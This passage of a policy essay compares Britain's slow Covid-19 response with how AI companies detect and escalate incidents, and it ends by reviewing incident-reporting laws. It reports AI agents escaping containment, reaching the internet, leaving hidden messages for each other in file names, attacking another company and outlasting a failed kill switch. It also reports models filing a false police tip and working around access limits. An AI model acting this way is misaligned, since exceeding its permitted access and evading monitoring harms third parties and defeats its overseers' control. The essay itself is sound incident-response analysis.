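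This estimate warrants caution because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying the incident, so the system ought to do well on it. METR's investigators also did not check the claim. More importantly, a page on 10 July would not have been the first warning, since staff had investigated one in June and let the test continue. By this estimate, they would have had enough time to act, but whether they did would have depended on what they thought the page meant. OpenAI has since written rules for when staff must pause a run, and these may matter more than the earlier page.

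### The training pauses

OpenAI slowed or stopped its own work several times after July, and reports count the pauses differently. The 25 July order covered one model and those derived from it. In August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, and kept its largest planned run on hold. A wider pause followed in September. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made since July had proved insufficient.

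The September incident began on Sunday the 20th, when an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have shut the run down automatically, but the kill switch did not work. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

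In July, by contrast, more than 11 days passed between agents regaining internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Detection was much faster by September, but the whole response still took about two and three-quarter hours, and nearly 90% of that came after a person had acknowledged the alert. Perhaps the person assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. If so, a device meant to save time added to the delay, because people who expect a machine to act may wait before acting themselves.

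OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's decision to halt training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. OpenAI announced this on 25 September, five days after the escape. The model involved will not resume training.

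OpenAI's September decision looks better than the one it made in early July, when it repaired the server and restarted within two days. In September it stopped similar work after one successful escape, which was less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, until it had looked for other gaps. Customers barely noticed because ChatGPT and the company's public services kept running, according to 千龙网's Chinese news report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

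In the same week, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Withholding a release is different from pausing training. It protects the public from a model, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were already running inside OpenAI.

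Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person, so blocking does not have to wait for someone to respond.

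### Anthropic's late discoveries

Some of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer, though they did not grow. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

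That search had missed some transcripts with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. They included a fourth case, from January, that had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The wider search makes the final count fairly believable, but for a few weeks the public figure was too low, like the UK's count of 39 Covid-19 cases, because people had counted only what they were able to look at.

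Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers further cases, in which Claude acted on real websites during tests and everyday internal work. Claude submitted forms it should not have, ran commands on an outside server and worked around limits on what it could access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the cases much less serious than the earlier intrusions.

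The case that attracted the most attention was a false tip to the police. On the night of 18 July, in a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page, from the Philadelphia Police Department, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the page's form, writing that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told it not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms.

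Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip to 28 September, 72 days after the test. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. The department called the "two-month" delay unacceptable, though nearly 12 weeks had passed between the night of the test and the day Anthropic told the police.

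The delay did little harm here, because a single false tip doesn't multiply and the spam filter had caught it. It is still a poor sign, because the evidence was in Anthropic's logs from the first night and the same checks might have taken just as long to find something that was spreading. The nine days are harder to excuse than the 72, since by then Anthropic knew that the tip was false and the police did not. If a detective had been following up the tip, nine days of work on a real murder case would have been wasted.

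Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the suspension will last until the company has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The measure is blunt but sensible for this kind of failure. The new classifier would probably not have caught the test that produced the false tip, because it looks for unexpected internet access and that test was supposed to use the internet.

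OpenAI was also slow to report an incident outside the company. In June, one of its agents got past restrictions on an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

### Were the companies faster than governments in 2020?

In calendar days, OpenAI was about as slow as the UK government. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thought the threat should have been clear by the end of January 2020, 52 days before the lockdown. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests 54 days after the team's first sighting.

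The resemblance is partly a coincidence, because the harm grew so differently. UK infections grew at a fairly steady rate through February and March 2020, so each week of delay multiplied them by a similar factor. At OpenAI, very little visible harm occurred in the first month, and then most of it occurred within five days. A day's delay by ministers in March was between a quarter and a third of the time infections took to double, whereas the explosive growth in the number of agents on the evening of 8 July lasted less than a day.

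People lost time in similar ways in both cases. In the UK, scientists had alarming information weeks before ministers acted on it. At OpenAI, a team knew about forbidden internet access in May, responders knew about the message exchange in June, and the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp its importance in early July.

Weekends may have contributed to the delays. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, with 5 July part of the Independence Day weekend, and the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Four alerts are too few to prove much, but agents keep working on weekends, when most of the people who supervise them are off. The UK's Cabinet and its emergency committee similarly stopped meeting for a school holiday in February 2020, though that gap was longer and the threat, COVID-19, was slower.

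OpenAI had much less reason to hesitate than ministers considering a lockdown. Stopping an internal test only delays some research, and staff can restart it when they know more. If a needless pause does a tenth as much harm as waiting would add when the alarm is real, a chance of about one in 11 that the alarm is real justifies pausing. The threshold on 27 June may well have been lower, since the test could have restarted on Monday.

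### Where hindsight makes the signals clearer

OpenAI compiled the list of three alerts and an early sighting afterwards, by reviewing millions of records for the particular behaviour, and left out whatever had turned out not to matter. The list makes the outcome look obvious, but the people involved never saw such a list.

In May, an agent that used the internet without permission would have looked like ordinary cheating. Models often find shortcuts to their tasks, and OpenAI says most of the cheating it sees involves looking up answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a file. Some of the activity on 26 May took place in unrelated research, and the company has found no evidence linking that part to the later breach. It would have been reasonable to file a bug report, but probably not to take no further action for a month.

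The alert of 27 June was ambiguous for another reason. ExploitGym tests whether models can attack software, so a security monitor that alerts during the test may only be detecting the test's intended activity. Responders who traced the alert to an evaluation had, in a sense, found an innocent explanation. But that explanation did not account for why agents were communicating when the test gave them no reason to. This clue was available at the time, but recognizing it as the dangerous part takes some imagination.

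Hugging Face's disclosure also looks more revealing now than it did on 16 July. It described autonomous agents that seemed to be built on security research tools, and OpenAI had been running thousands of agents on a security test that week. But Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards removed or an open-weight one, and many people could have been running either.

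The decision to resume on 7 July is the easiest to criticise without hindsight. By then OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal server, and the outage had shown how active the agents were. Leaders could have asked what the agents had been doing for the past week without foreseeing an attack on another company, and a few more days' pause would have given them time to find out. They decided to resume because they did not know about the message exchange, which responders had known about for more than a week.

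The judgement on 27 June is harder to assess because OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts its staff investigated that spring and dismissed correctly. Dismissing this one was careless if there were only a few, but if there were hundreds, it was a mistake most engineers would have made.

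## How can a warning from another country or company be read in time?

Northern Italy had Europe's first large Covid-19 outbreak, and British officials could watch it for a month before their own country locked down. An AI company that hears about an accident at a competitor must likewise work out whether the same thing could happen in its own systems, usually from someone else's incomplete account.

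### What the UK saw in Italy

IDSA's *Italy’s COVID-19 Crisis and Response* reports that Italy declared a state of emergency on 31 January 2020, one day after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international one. But Italy's testing rules covered only people who had come from China or met someone who had. Three weeks later, an anaesthetist in Codogno, a town in Lombardy, suspected Covid-19 in a 38-year-old man who did not fit the rules. He tested positive on 21 February and became Italy's first known case with no direct link to China. Two days later, the government sealed off a cluster of towns, barring anyone from leaving and closing schools, museums and public offices (Sanfelid, 2025).

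Late that evening Imran Shafi, a private secretary to Boris Johnson, emailed Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies unit, and the government's chief scientific and medical advisers, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty. Shafi expected Johnson to ask at 9 a.m. the next day whether the UK would do what Italy had done if the UK had a similar outbreak. Hammond (2020), in *Coronavirus / Italy*, replied at 7:44 a.m. that the government would follow scientific advice and that it was "hard to pre-judge that for a hypothetical situation". At 8:30 a.m. Vallance and Whitty wrote that an outbreak like Italy's could well occur in the UK and that the government should plan for it. They also warned against ineffective measures that would be hard to undo.

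Within three days of the first Lombardy case, the advisers had judged that the warning applied. That evening, 28 days before the lockdown, Shafi wrote that the decisions ahead had so far been "fairly abstract" for Johnson, and Hammond replied that staff were holding workshops to work out what those decisions would be.

### Three ways to miss a warning

A government can fail to receive a foreign warning, think it doesn't apply at home, or believe it but not act, and each of these failures needs a different remedy.

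The UK had little trouble receiving warnings. On 3 January 2020 England's deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, forwarded a bulletin about 27 pneumonia patients in Wuhan to an Oxford professor and asked for any "whispers" from Chinese colleagues. The email appears in BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*.

Italy's warning was itself out of date, though. The virus had probably been spreading in Lombardy since January, and a country's case count includes only the infections its testing finds. This made it hard to tell how far behind Italy the UK was. On 12 March Vallance told reporters that the gap was perhaps four weeks. Measured by deaths, it was about two and a half weeks. Italy had recorded 827 deaths by 11 March, and the UK passed that number on 28 March. If infections were doubling every three and a half days, an 11-day error meant the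 UK had about nine times as many infections as the four-week estimate implied.

Some people at the top of government thought Italy's experience did not apply. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, told the Inquiry that Johnson felt Italy was "overreacting" and that others were "laughing at the Italians", as City AM's *No10 on ‘back foot’ from Brexit when Covid struck* reported. MacNamara was recalling this more than three years later, but her account is consistent with a notebook entry, apparently from 28 February, in which Shafi recorded Johnson's view that overreaction did the biggest damage.

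UK officials also had a more respectable reason to discount the news from Italy. Their strategy was to slow the epidemic, not to stop it. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 October 2023* (2023), Shafi explains that officials therefore judged other countries' measures unsuitable for the UK. This meant they could follow events in Italy closely without asking whether their own strategy was right.

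But after 24 February the main failure was that people who believed the warning did not act. On 25 February officials asked for a four- or five-page note for Johnson on the country's preparations, and it was ready three days later. On 26 February Van-Tam told the government's emergency committee that the virus was spreading steadily in Italy, which had heavy travel to and from the UK. The committee then discussed emergency legislation and how to cope with a very large number of deaths. Shafi told the Inquiry that there had been too little focus on preventing those deaths.

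In a paper that officials circulated on 4 March, scientists estimated what each possible measure would achieve, but SAGE, the scientific advisory group, recommended none of them. "Social distancing" in that paper meant a 25% cut in contacts at work, with shops still open. On 9 March Shafi received charts showing that patients would far outnumber hospital beds, and wrote that it was "frightening that even if we pull all levers we are still overwhelmed". On 14 March the minister Michael Gove said "Go now!" at a meeting with Johnson, but it ended without a decision to lock down. Shafi said quite a few people had understood the danger by then, but it took a while "to get through the system".

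Part of the difficulty was that Shafi, a fairly junior official, would have had to question the whole approach. Another part was that Whitty, the Inquiry found, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait for the WHO (Pym, *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*).

The transcript needs careful reading because the Inquiry's lawyer supplied many of its harshest descriptions, and Shafi accepted only some of them. He pointed out that in late February the official advice was that a pandemic was increasingly likely, not that it was the most likely outcome. That was a fair reason not to close every school on 26 February, but a poor reason to have no detailed plan for closing them, because planning wastes little effort if the virus never comes. *9 Shocking Things We Learnt From The Official Report* quotes the Inquiry's conclusion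 that the crisis in Italy "should have prompted urgent planning across the four nations".

People much closer to the outbreak also underestimated it. In *How the UK failed to listen to Italian doctors' warnings about coronavirus* (Marsi, 2020), the director of a large hospital in Brescia said staff had thought six extra intensive care beds would be enough, but they ended up with 70.

Italy eventually changed British minds. By SAGE's meeting on 10 March, members were hearing that doctors in northern Italy had to choose which patients got a ventilator, and Italy had just locked down the whole country. Until then, many British scientists had thought that only China would impose a lockdown. They may have learned more from Italy's response than from its outbreak, because they had known since January that the virus was dangerous but not that a European democracy could order its people to stay at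 home.

### The international alarm for disease

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country and exist largely so that governments hear about dangerous outbreaks elsewhere. A country must notify the WHO of even a single case of any of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype.

For any other event, national officials work through four questions:

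- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

A country must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to send the notification. For a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause, the answer to the first two questions is yes, so nobody has to establish that it spreads between people before notifying the WHO.

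The WHO can also use news reports and other unofficial sources. It then asks the country concerned to confirm them, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply. The WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by the city's health commission. It asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January.

The WHO's director-general can then declare a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting a committee of experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree. The director-general declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were about 100 known cases outside China. A declaration allows the WHO to recommend temporary measures, but a country that ignores them faces no penalty.

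Most governments did little in response. *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, the 2021 report that the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response wrote at the WHO's request, concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. The panel considered the month after the declaration a greater loss than this delay, because too many countries chose to wait and see. Many reacted more strongly on 11 March, when the WHO started calling the outbreak a pandemic, although that word had no legal force under the regulations.

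An earlier WHO declaration would probably have helped less than it seems. Italy responded within a day and still missed its own outbreak for three weeks. Australia and New Zealand restricted travel from mainland China within days of the declaration, although the WHO had advised against travel restrictions. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member and had the worst access to the WHO's official channels, opened its command centre ten days before the declaration. All these governments had roughly the same information as the UK, so better delivery of warnings could not have closed much of the gap between their responses.

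The Panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about an outbreak without the affected country's approval, send investigators at short notice and declare emergencies as a precaution. Governments have given it much less power. In 2024 they amended the regulations to create a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The amendments also require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. They took effect in most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

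The WHO could use the new alarm early, since a high risk of wide spread is enough to justify it. But neither alarm obliges a government to take any particular step at home. Negotiators also discussed a lower alert level for worrying events that were not yet emergencies, but left it out. The lower level might have been more useful, because a committee that can only declare an emergency or issue no alert has good reason to hesitate.

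The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, is mostly about preparation and supplies. It aims to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of participating manufacturers' production of vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half as a donation. When members adopted the agreement, they still had to negotiate the annex governing this access, and countries could not sign until that was done. The agreement expressly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or travel bans. It could make a response fairer and better supplied, but it does little to shorten the weeks between hearing a warning and acting on it.

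### Exchanging plans before an AI emergency

Shafi emailed Hammond to ask for an if-then plan for what to do if an outbreak like Italy's happened at home. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies make such plans in advance and share them with one another.

The leading AI companies have safety policies with triggers, such as a rule to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability. But these triggers mostly concern events inside one company. Mengesha describes a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. It is unclear how dangerous that would be, and current policies contain no explicit trigger or procedure for it. In an emergency, the people involved would be discussing it for the first time, or guessing what the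 others would do.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and for each one, every participant would file a plan in a standard format stating what would make it act, what it would do and which resources it had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans, look for gaps and run exercises to test the plans. The scenarios could be widely available, but only participants and the authority would see the plans.

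Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and run copies on rented computers. The developer plans to telephone the cloud company and have the copies shut down. The cloud company's plan requires its lawyers to see written evidence before it shuts down a paying customer. Each plan is sensible, but together they delay the shutdown by a night, a problem that anyone comparing the two plans would notice within minutes.

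Mengesha expects companies to resist because each would pay for preparation that benefits everybody, and because vague plans leave managers free to bargain or change their minds. The registry could therefore reward good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. Participants might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

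Nobody has tried this for AI, and the experiments Mengesha cites in support are weaker evidence than they seem. In them, groups must contribute enough money to avoid a climate disaster, and cooperation collapses when the players do not know how much is enough. That uncertainty is mainly about the danger, whereas exchanging plans reduces uncertainty about the other players. Companies that know one another's triggers could still all set them too high. Some conditional plans even allow less caution. Mengesha notes that under Anthropic's 2025 proposals, a developer could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of ability without them.

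Mengesha concedes that participants might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or treat filing as a substitute for preparing. Worldwide participation is also unrealistic while governments distrust each other. Mengesha would therefore start within one country, between two allies or among a few companies, using procedures compatible enough to be combined later. This would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises, and two companies could begin with a meeting.

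### Institutions that exist before the crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House (2026) are less hopeful about agreement in advance. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that rivalry between the US and China, weak international institutions and companies' control of the relevant information make binding global coordination nearly impossible for now. They think a crisis might briefly change that, and they studied three earlier crises to see what made the difference.

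| Crisis | How Wilkinson and colleagues class the response | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Interventionist | Central banks and an international forum of financial regulators, which governments turned into the stronger Financial Stability Board |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Networked | National cybersecurity agencies and an informal network of researchers |
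| Covid-19, from 2019 | Improvised | The WHO and the International Health Regulations |

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crisis response works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. How people describe the event also matters, because governments treat an isolated failure differently from a shared threat.

WannaCry shows both the value and the limits of a network. The program spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries within days. A British researcher examining it registered a web address he had found in its code, which turned out to stop most of the spread within hours of the outbreak. He didn't need any government's permission to do this. But Microsoft had published a fix for the underlying flaw two months earlier, and the National Health Service's own digital agency had told hospitals to install it. Many had not, even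 though the warning had reached them in good time from a source they trusted. The attack disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts.

Three cases, chosen for their variety, can't prove that existing institutions cause better responses, and Covid-19 doesn't fit that conclusion well. The WHO was more than 70 years old and had binding rules for outbreaks, but governments still improvised. In addition to existing institutions, the bankers and security researchers had people who already dealt with each other every week and could act themselves.

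Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties that governments could adopt quickly after a crisis, and setting up diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War hotlines. They also want national AI safety and security institutes to have a formal role in responding to crises, and the funding to carry it out. The back-channels would be more useful in the first hours, provided they are staffed around the clock, while the treaties would help mainly in the following months.

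### The channels that exist now

Most of the channels through which AI companies and governments could warn each other grew up for some other purpose.

| Channel | What it carries | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Harms and some near misses, mostly from news reports | Days after the press coverage, which may come months after the event |
| International network of government AI institutes | Testing methods and the results of joint tests | Months |
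| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities, in confidence between member companies | Possibly fast, but outsiders can't check |
| Cybersecurity agencies and vulnerability reports | Software flaws, stolen credentials and traces of intruders | Hours to days in urgent cases |
| Companies' own announcements | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Days to months |

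The databases are good for finding patterns. The OECD's monitor searches the news automatically, so it can pick up a story quickly, but it can't find incidents that haven't been in the news. Databases also describe what happened more often than what responders did about it. Mengesha's registry is meant to supply information about the response.

The network of institutes began in 2024 with ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. The name it adopted in late 2025 fairly describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. The people who run its joint tests know one another and understand the models, so they would be sensible people to call in an emergency, but these contacts are not a substitute for a duty officer and a rule about when to call.

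Sharing between companies is probably the most promising channel in a fast incident, since companies see the evidence first. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. However, the company that needs the warning may be outside the forum. Hugging Face published its account of the July 2026 intrusion five days after the attack began, and OpenAI took another four days to connect the intrusion with its own agents.

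Cybersecurity has the fastest channels because its practitioners have had decades to agree on what a warning should contain. A useful warning includes something the recipient can search for, such as an address the intruder used or the version number of the faulty software. A company told that another company's agents "left messages for each other in the names of files on a shared server" could check for this that afternoon, but it would have nothing to look for if told only that the agents "behaved unexpectedly." AI also has no equivalent of the international scale for nuclear accidents, which Mengesha mentions as a way for people in different countries to understand quickly how serious an event is.

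### Who is the Italy of AI?

When a company releases a flawed model in every country on the same day, no government has weeks to see what happens in neighbouring countries first. The regulations for disease, which give a country 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report it, would also be far too slow. Harm that doubled every three days would double once in that time, but harm that doubled every six hours would double 12 times, growing to about 4,000 times its original size.

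However, companies develop models of similar ability months apart, and they use the newest ones internally before releasing them. The company with the most capable model is therefore likely to see a new kind of misbehaviour first, and its competitors will meet it when their own models catch up. That company's experience can warn the others as Italy's warned the UK, and they could easily have more time than the month the UK had.

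OpenAI's near misses in 2026 could have served as a warning to other companies. If OpenAI had told its competitors in May what its staff had seen, each could have searched its own records about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI announced its role in the attack, and nine days later Anthropic reported three cases of its own. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's disclosure helped prompt Anthropic to look. When OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, every company with a similar device had reason to test its own the next morning.

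A warning about an AI incident at another company is harder to interpret than a warning about a virus in another country. A virus infects Italians and Britons in much the same way, but two AI models may behave differently, and so may the same model with different tools and permissions. A company can always find some difference between its own system and the competitor's, and the difference will often be real.

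A country or company that gives a warning may suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant within days of identifying it, and other governments promptly banned flights from southern Africa. An AI company that reports a near miss risks lawsuits, bad press and revealing how capable its unreleased models are. Confidential sharing reduces these risks but leaves the public and smaller companies uninformed. A reasonable compromise is to send competitors the technical signs at once and publish the full account later.

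### Does the warning apply here?

Somebody who hears about an incident elsewhere can get a long way in an hour with five questions.

1. Do the conditions that allowed it exist here too? For the UK in February 2020, that meant travellers from northern Italy. For an AI company it means similar models, permissions, network connections or shared software.
2. Would our monitoring have noticed it? If not, the absence of alerts is no comfort. Italy had almost no known cases on 20 February because it was testing almost nobody who might have been one.
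3. Which difference is protecting us, and who has tested it? "Our agents can't reach the internet" is a claim that an engineer can try to disprove.
4. How far behind are we? The best measure depends little on how hard anyone is looking. Deaths were better than cases for comparing the UK with Italy, and a company might compare the dates on which its agents and its competitor's first got the same kind of access.
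5. If it started here tonight, what would we do first, and who could order it? In February 2020 the honest answer was that workshops were under way.

Whoever thinks the warning does not apply should have to show why. Few organisations could stop work every time a competitor had an accident, but they can start by searching their logs, which is much less disruptive. If searching does a hundredth as much harm as waiting would add in a real incident, a 1% chance that the same thing is happening in the organisation's own systems is enough to justify the search. Pausing a system needs stronger evidence, which the search may provide.

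## How should a warning reach someone who can act on it?

OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July 2026 because what on-call staff knew about the agents' messages had not reached the leaders in charge of incident response. A serious AI incident may need decisions at several levels, first inside the company and then outside it, and a warning can stop at any of them.

### From an engineer to a minister

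Suppose an AI company's monitoring system pages an engineer at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. One of the company's coding agents has logged in to a server at an electricity company, using a password that nobody gave it, and the number of servers it has entered is doubling every six hours.

The engineer only has to decide whether to wake someone, which takes much less evidence than working out what has happened. But people often try to work out what has happened first, partly because they want something definite to say when they call. They can usually think of an innocent explanation, such as a badly configured account, and on most nights it is right.

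The head of security then has to decide whether to stop the agent for every customer, and whether to tell the electricity company. By now the warning is a summary, and whoever shortened it may have cut the detail that mattered. It takes almost no effort to attach the original alert and a line about whatever the engineer could not explain. Lawyers often join at about this point to discuss what the company should admit. If the same meeting also has to decide how to stop the agent, the legal discussion can delay that decision.

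The company may owe reports to several regulators with different definitions and forms, and staff can lose hours working out which apply. A regulator has to decide whether anyone else is in danger and whom to call. It may have nobody on duty at the weekend, or nobody who can judge a technical claim. A regulator that only files the report doesn't help the electricity company, which needs to know which password to cancel.

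Ministers have to decide whether to use powers that only they hold, and their departments may first argue about which of them is responsible. An agent inside an electricity network could fall to the ministry for technology, energy or security. A minister who hears that an AI system is "behaving unexpectedly" will probably ask for more information. A specific question is easier to answer, such as "May we ask these two cloud companies to cut off the agent's accounts by noon, and may we go ahead if we can't reach you?"

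If the engineer takes two hours, the company's leaders six, the regulator 16 and the ministers 12, the warning takes 36 hours to get through, and the number of servers grows 64-fold. Much of that time is spent reading and finding the right people, which everyone could do at once. If the engineer's first call also sent a short notice to duty officers at the regulator and the ministry, the total might come closer to the longest single step, 16 hours, and the growth closer to sixfold. It would still take longer than 16 hours, because ministers can't decide much until the company tells them what it knows. Most such notices would also turn out to need no action, so the duty officers should only have to be ready.

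If each of the three handovers has an 80% chance of passing on a real warning, only about half of real warnings reach a minister. A second, independent route with the same odds would raise this to about three quarters, but the routes are not independent if both start with the same tired engineer. California's SB 53 offers a partial second route by protecting frontier developers' employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

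### The legal deadlines

Four sets of rules set time limits for telling an authority about a serious AI incident.

| Rule | What starts the clock | How long it runs | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system becomes aware of a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | The market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | Largely postponed along with the high-risk rules |
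| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Operating; voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply in another way |
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
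| New York, RAISE Act | The developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its deadlines will apply to little until those rules take effect. New York amended its law after signing it, moving its start to 2027. A presidential order of December 2025 opposed state AI laws, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress. California is still working out how to apply its law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that its choices will affect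 AI governance elsewhere.

All of these deadlines start when the company learns something, which may be long after the incident began. Anthropic discovered its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police 72 days after the test, and no such deadline would have started until then. A company can even benefit from not looking very hard, since this delays the deadline. New York's "good reason to believe" standard leaves less room for this.

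A harm that doubles every day is twice as large by California's 24-hour deadline, 8 times as large by New York's 72-hour deadline, and 32 times as large by the EU Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. By day 15 it would be more than 30,000 times as large, unless it ran out of targets first. If it doubles every six hours, it grows 16-fold within even a 24-hour limit.

Shorter limits are practical, because European banks already work to them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks in the financial sector, requires firms to send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

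### Reports for rescue and reports for learning

Some incident reports are requests for help, and others are for learning from what went wrong. A request for help can be three lines covering what happened, what to look for and whom to call. It has to reach someone on duty, and the sender must be free to correct it an hour later. A report for learning needs logs, causes and a timeline, and a good one may take weeks. If a company has to file this longer report before anyone will help, it will probably ask for help too late.

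SB 53 separates routine reports from urgent warnings fairly well. Companies must report an ordinary incident to one office within 15 days, and an immediate danger within 24 hours to an authority that can act on it. The EU's rules let a company send an incomplete first report and fill in the rest later. This speeds up reporting, but the report still goes to a supervisor who may not be able to contain the incident.

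The US federal government began building its own system in October 2026. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Within days, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents (Hoefer, 2026).

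The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the agent was acting mainly on an attacker's orders. Companies can also report near misses. This definition fits what happened at OpenAI in early July much better than one based on injuries would. Most of what the guidance asks for is useful for learning from incidents: preserving evidence, reconstructing what agents did, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before restarting. The U.S. Senate's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), also concentrates on how the government tracks and processes incidents.

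State officials said that July's breach of Hugging Face, the best-known incident of the year, fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under California's law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU. GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use, which is where the July incident began.

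### A test of the triggers

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules for escalating AI incidents would catch the ones they were meant to catch. They reviewed laws and procedures in AI, health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and reduced 27 candidate questions to eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident can anyone be about that?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
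3. Has a model helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, has someone stolen its weights, or has its developer lost control of it? Any of these triggers escalation at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
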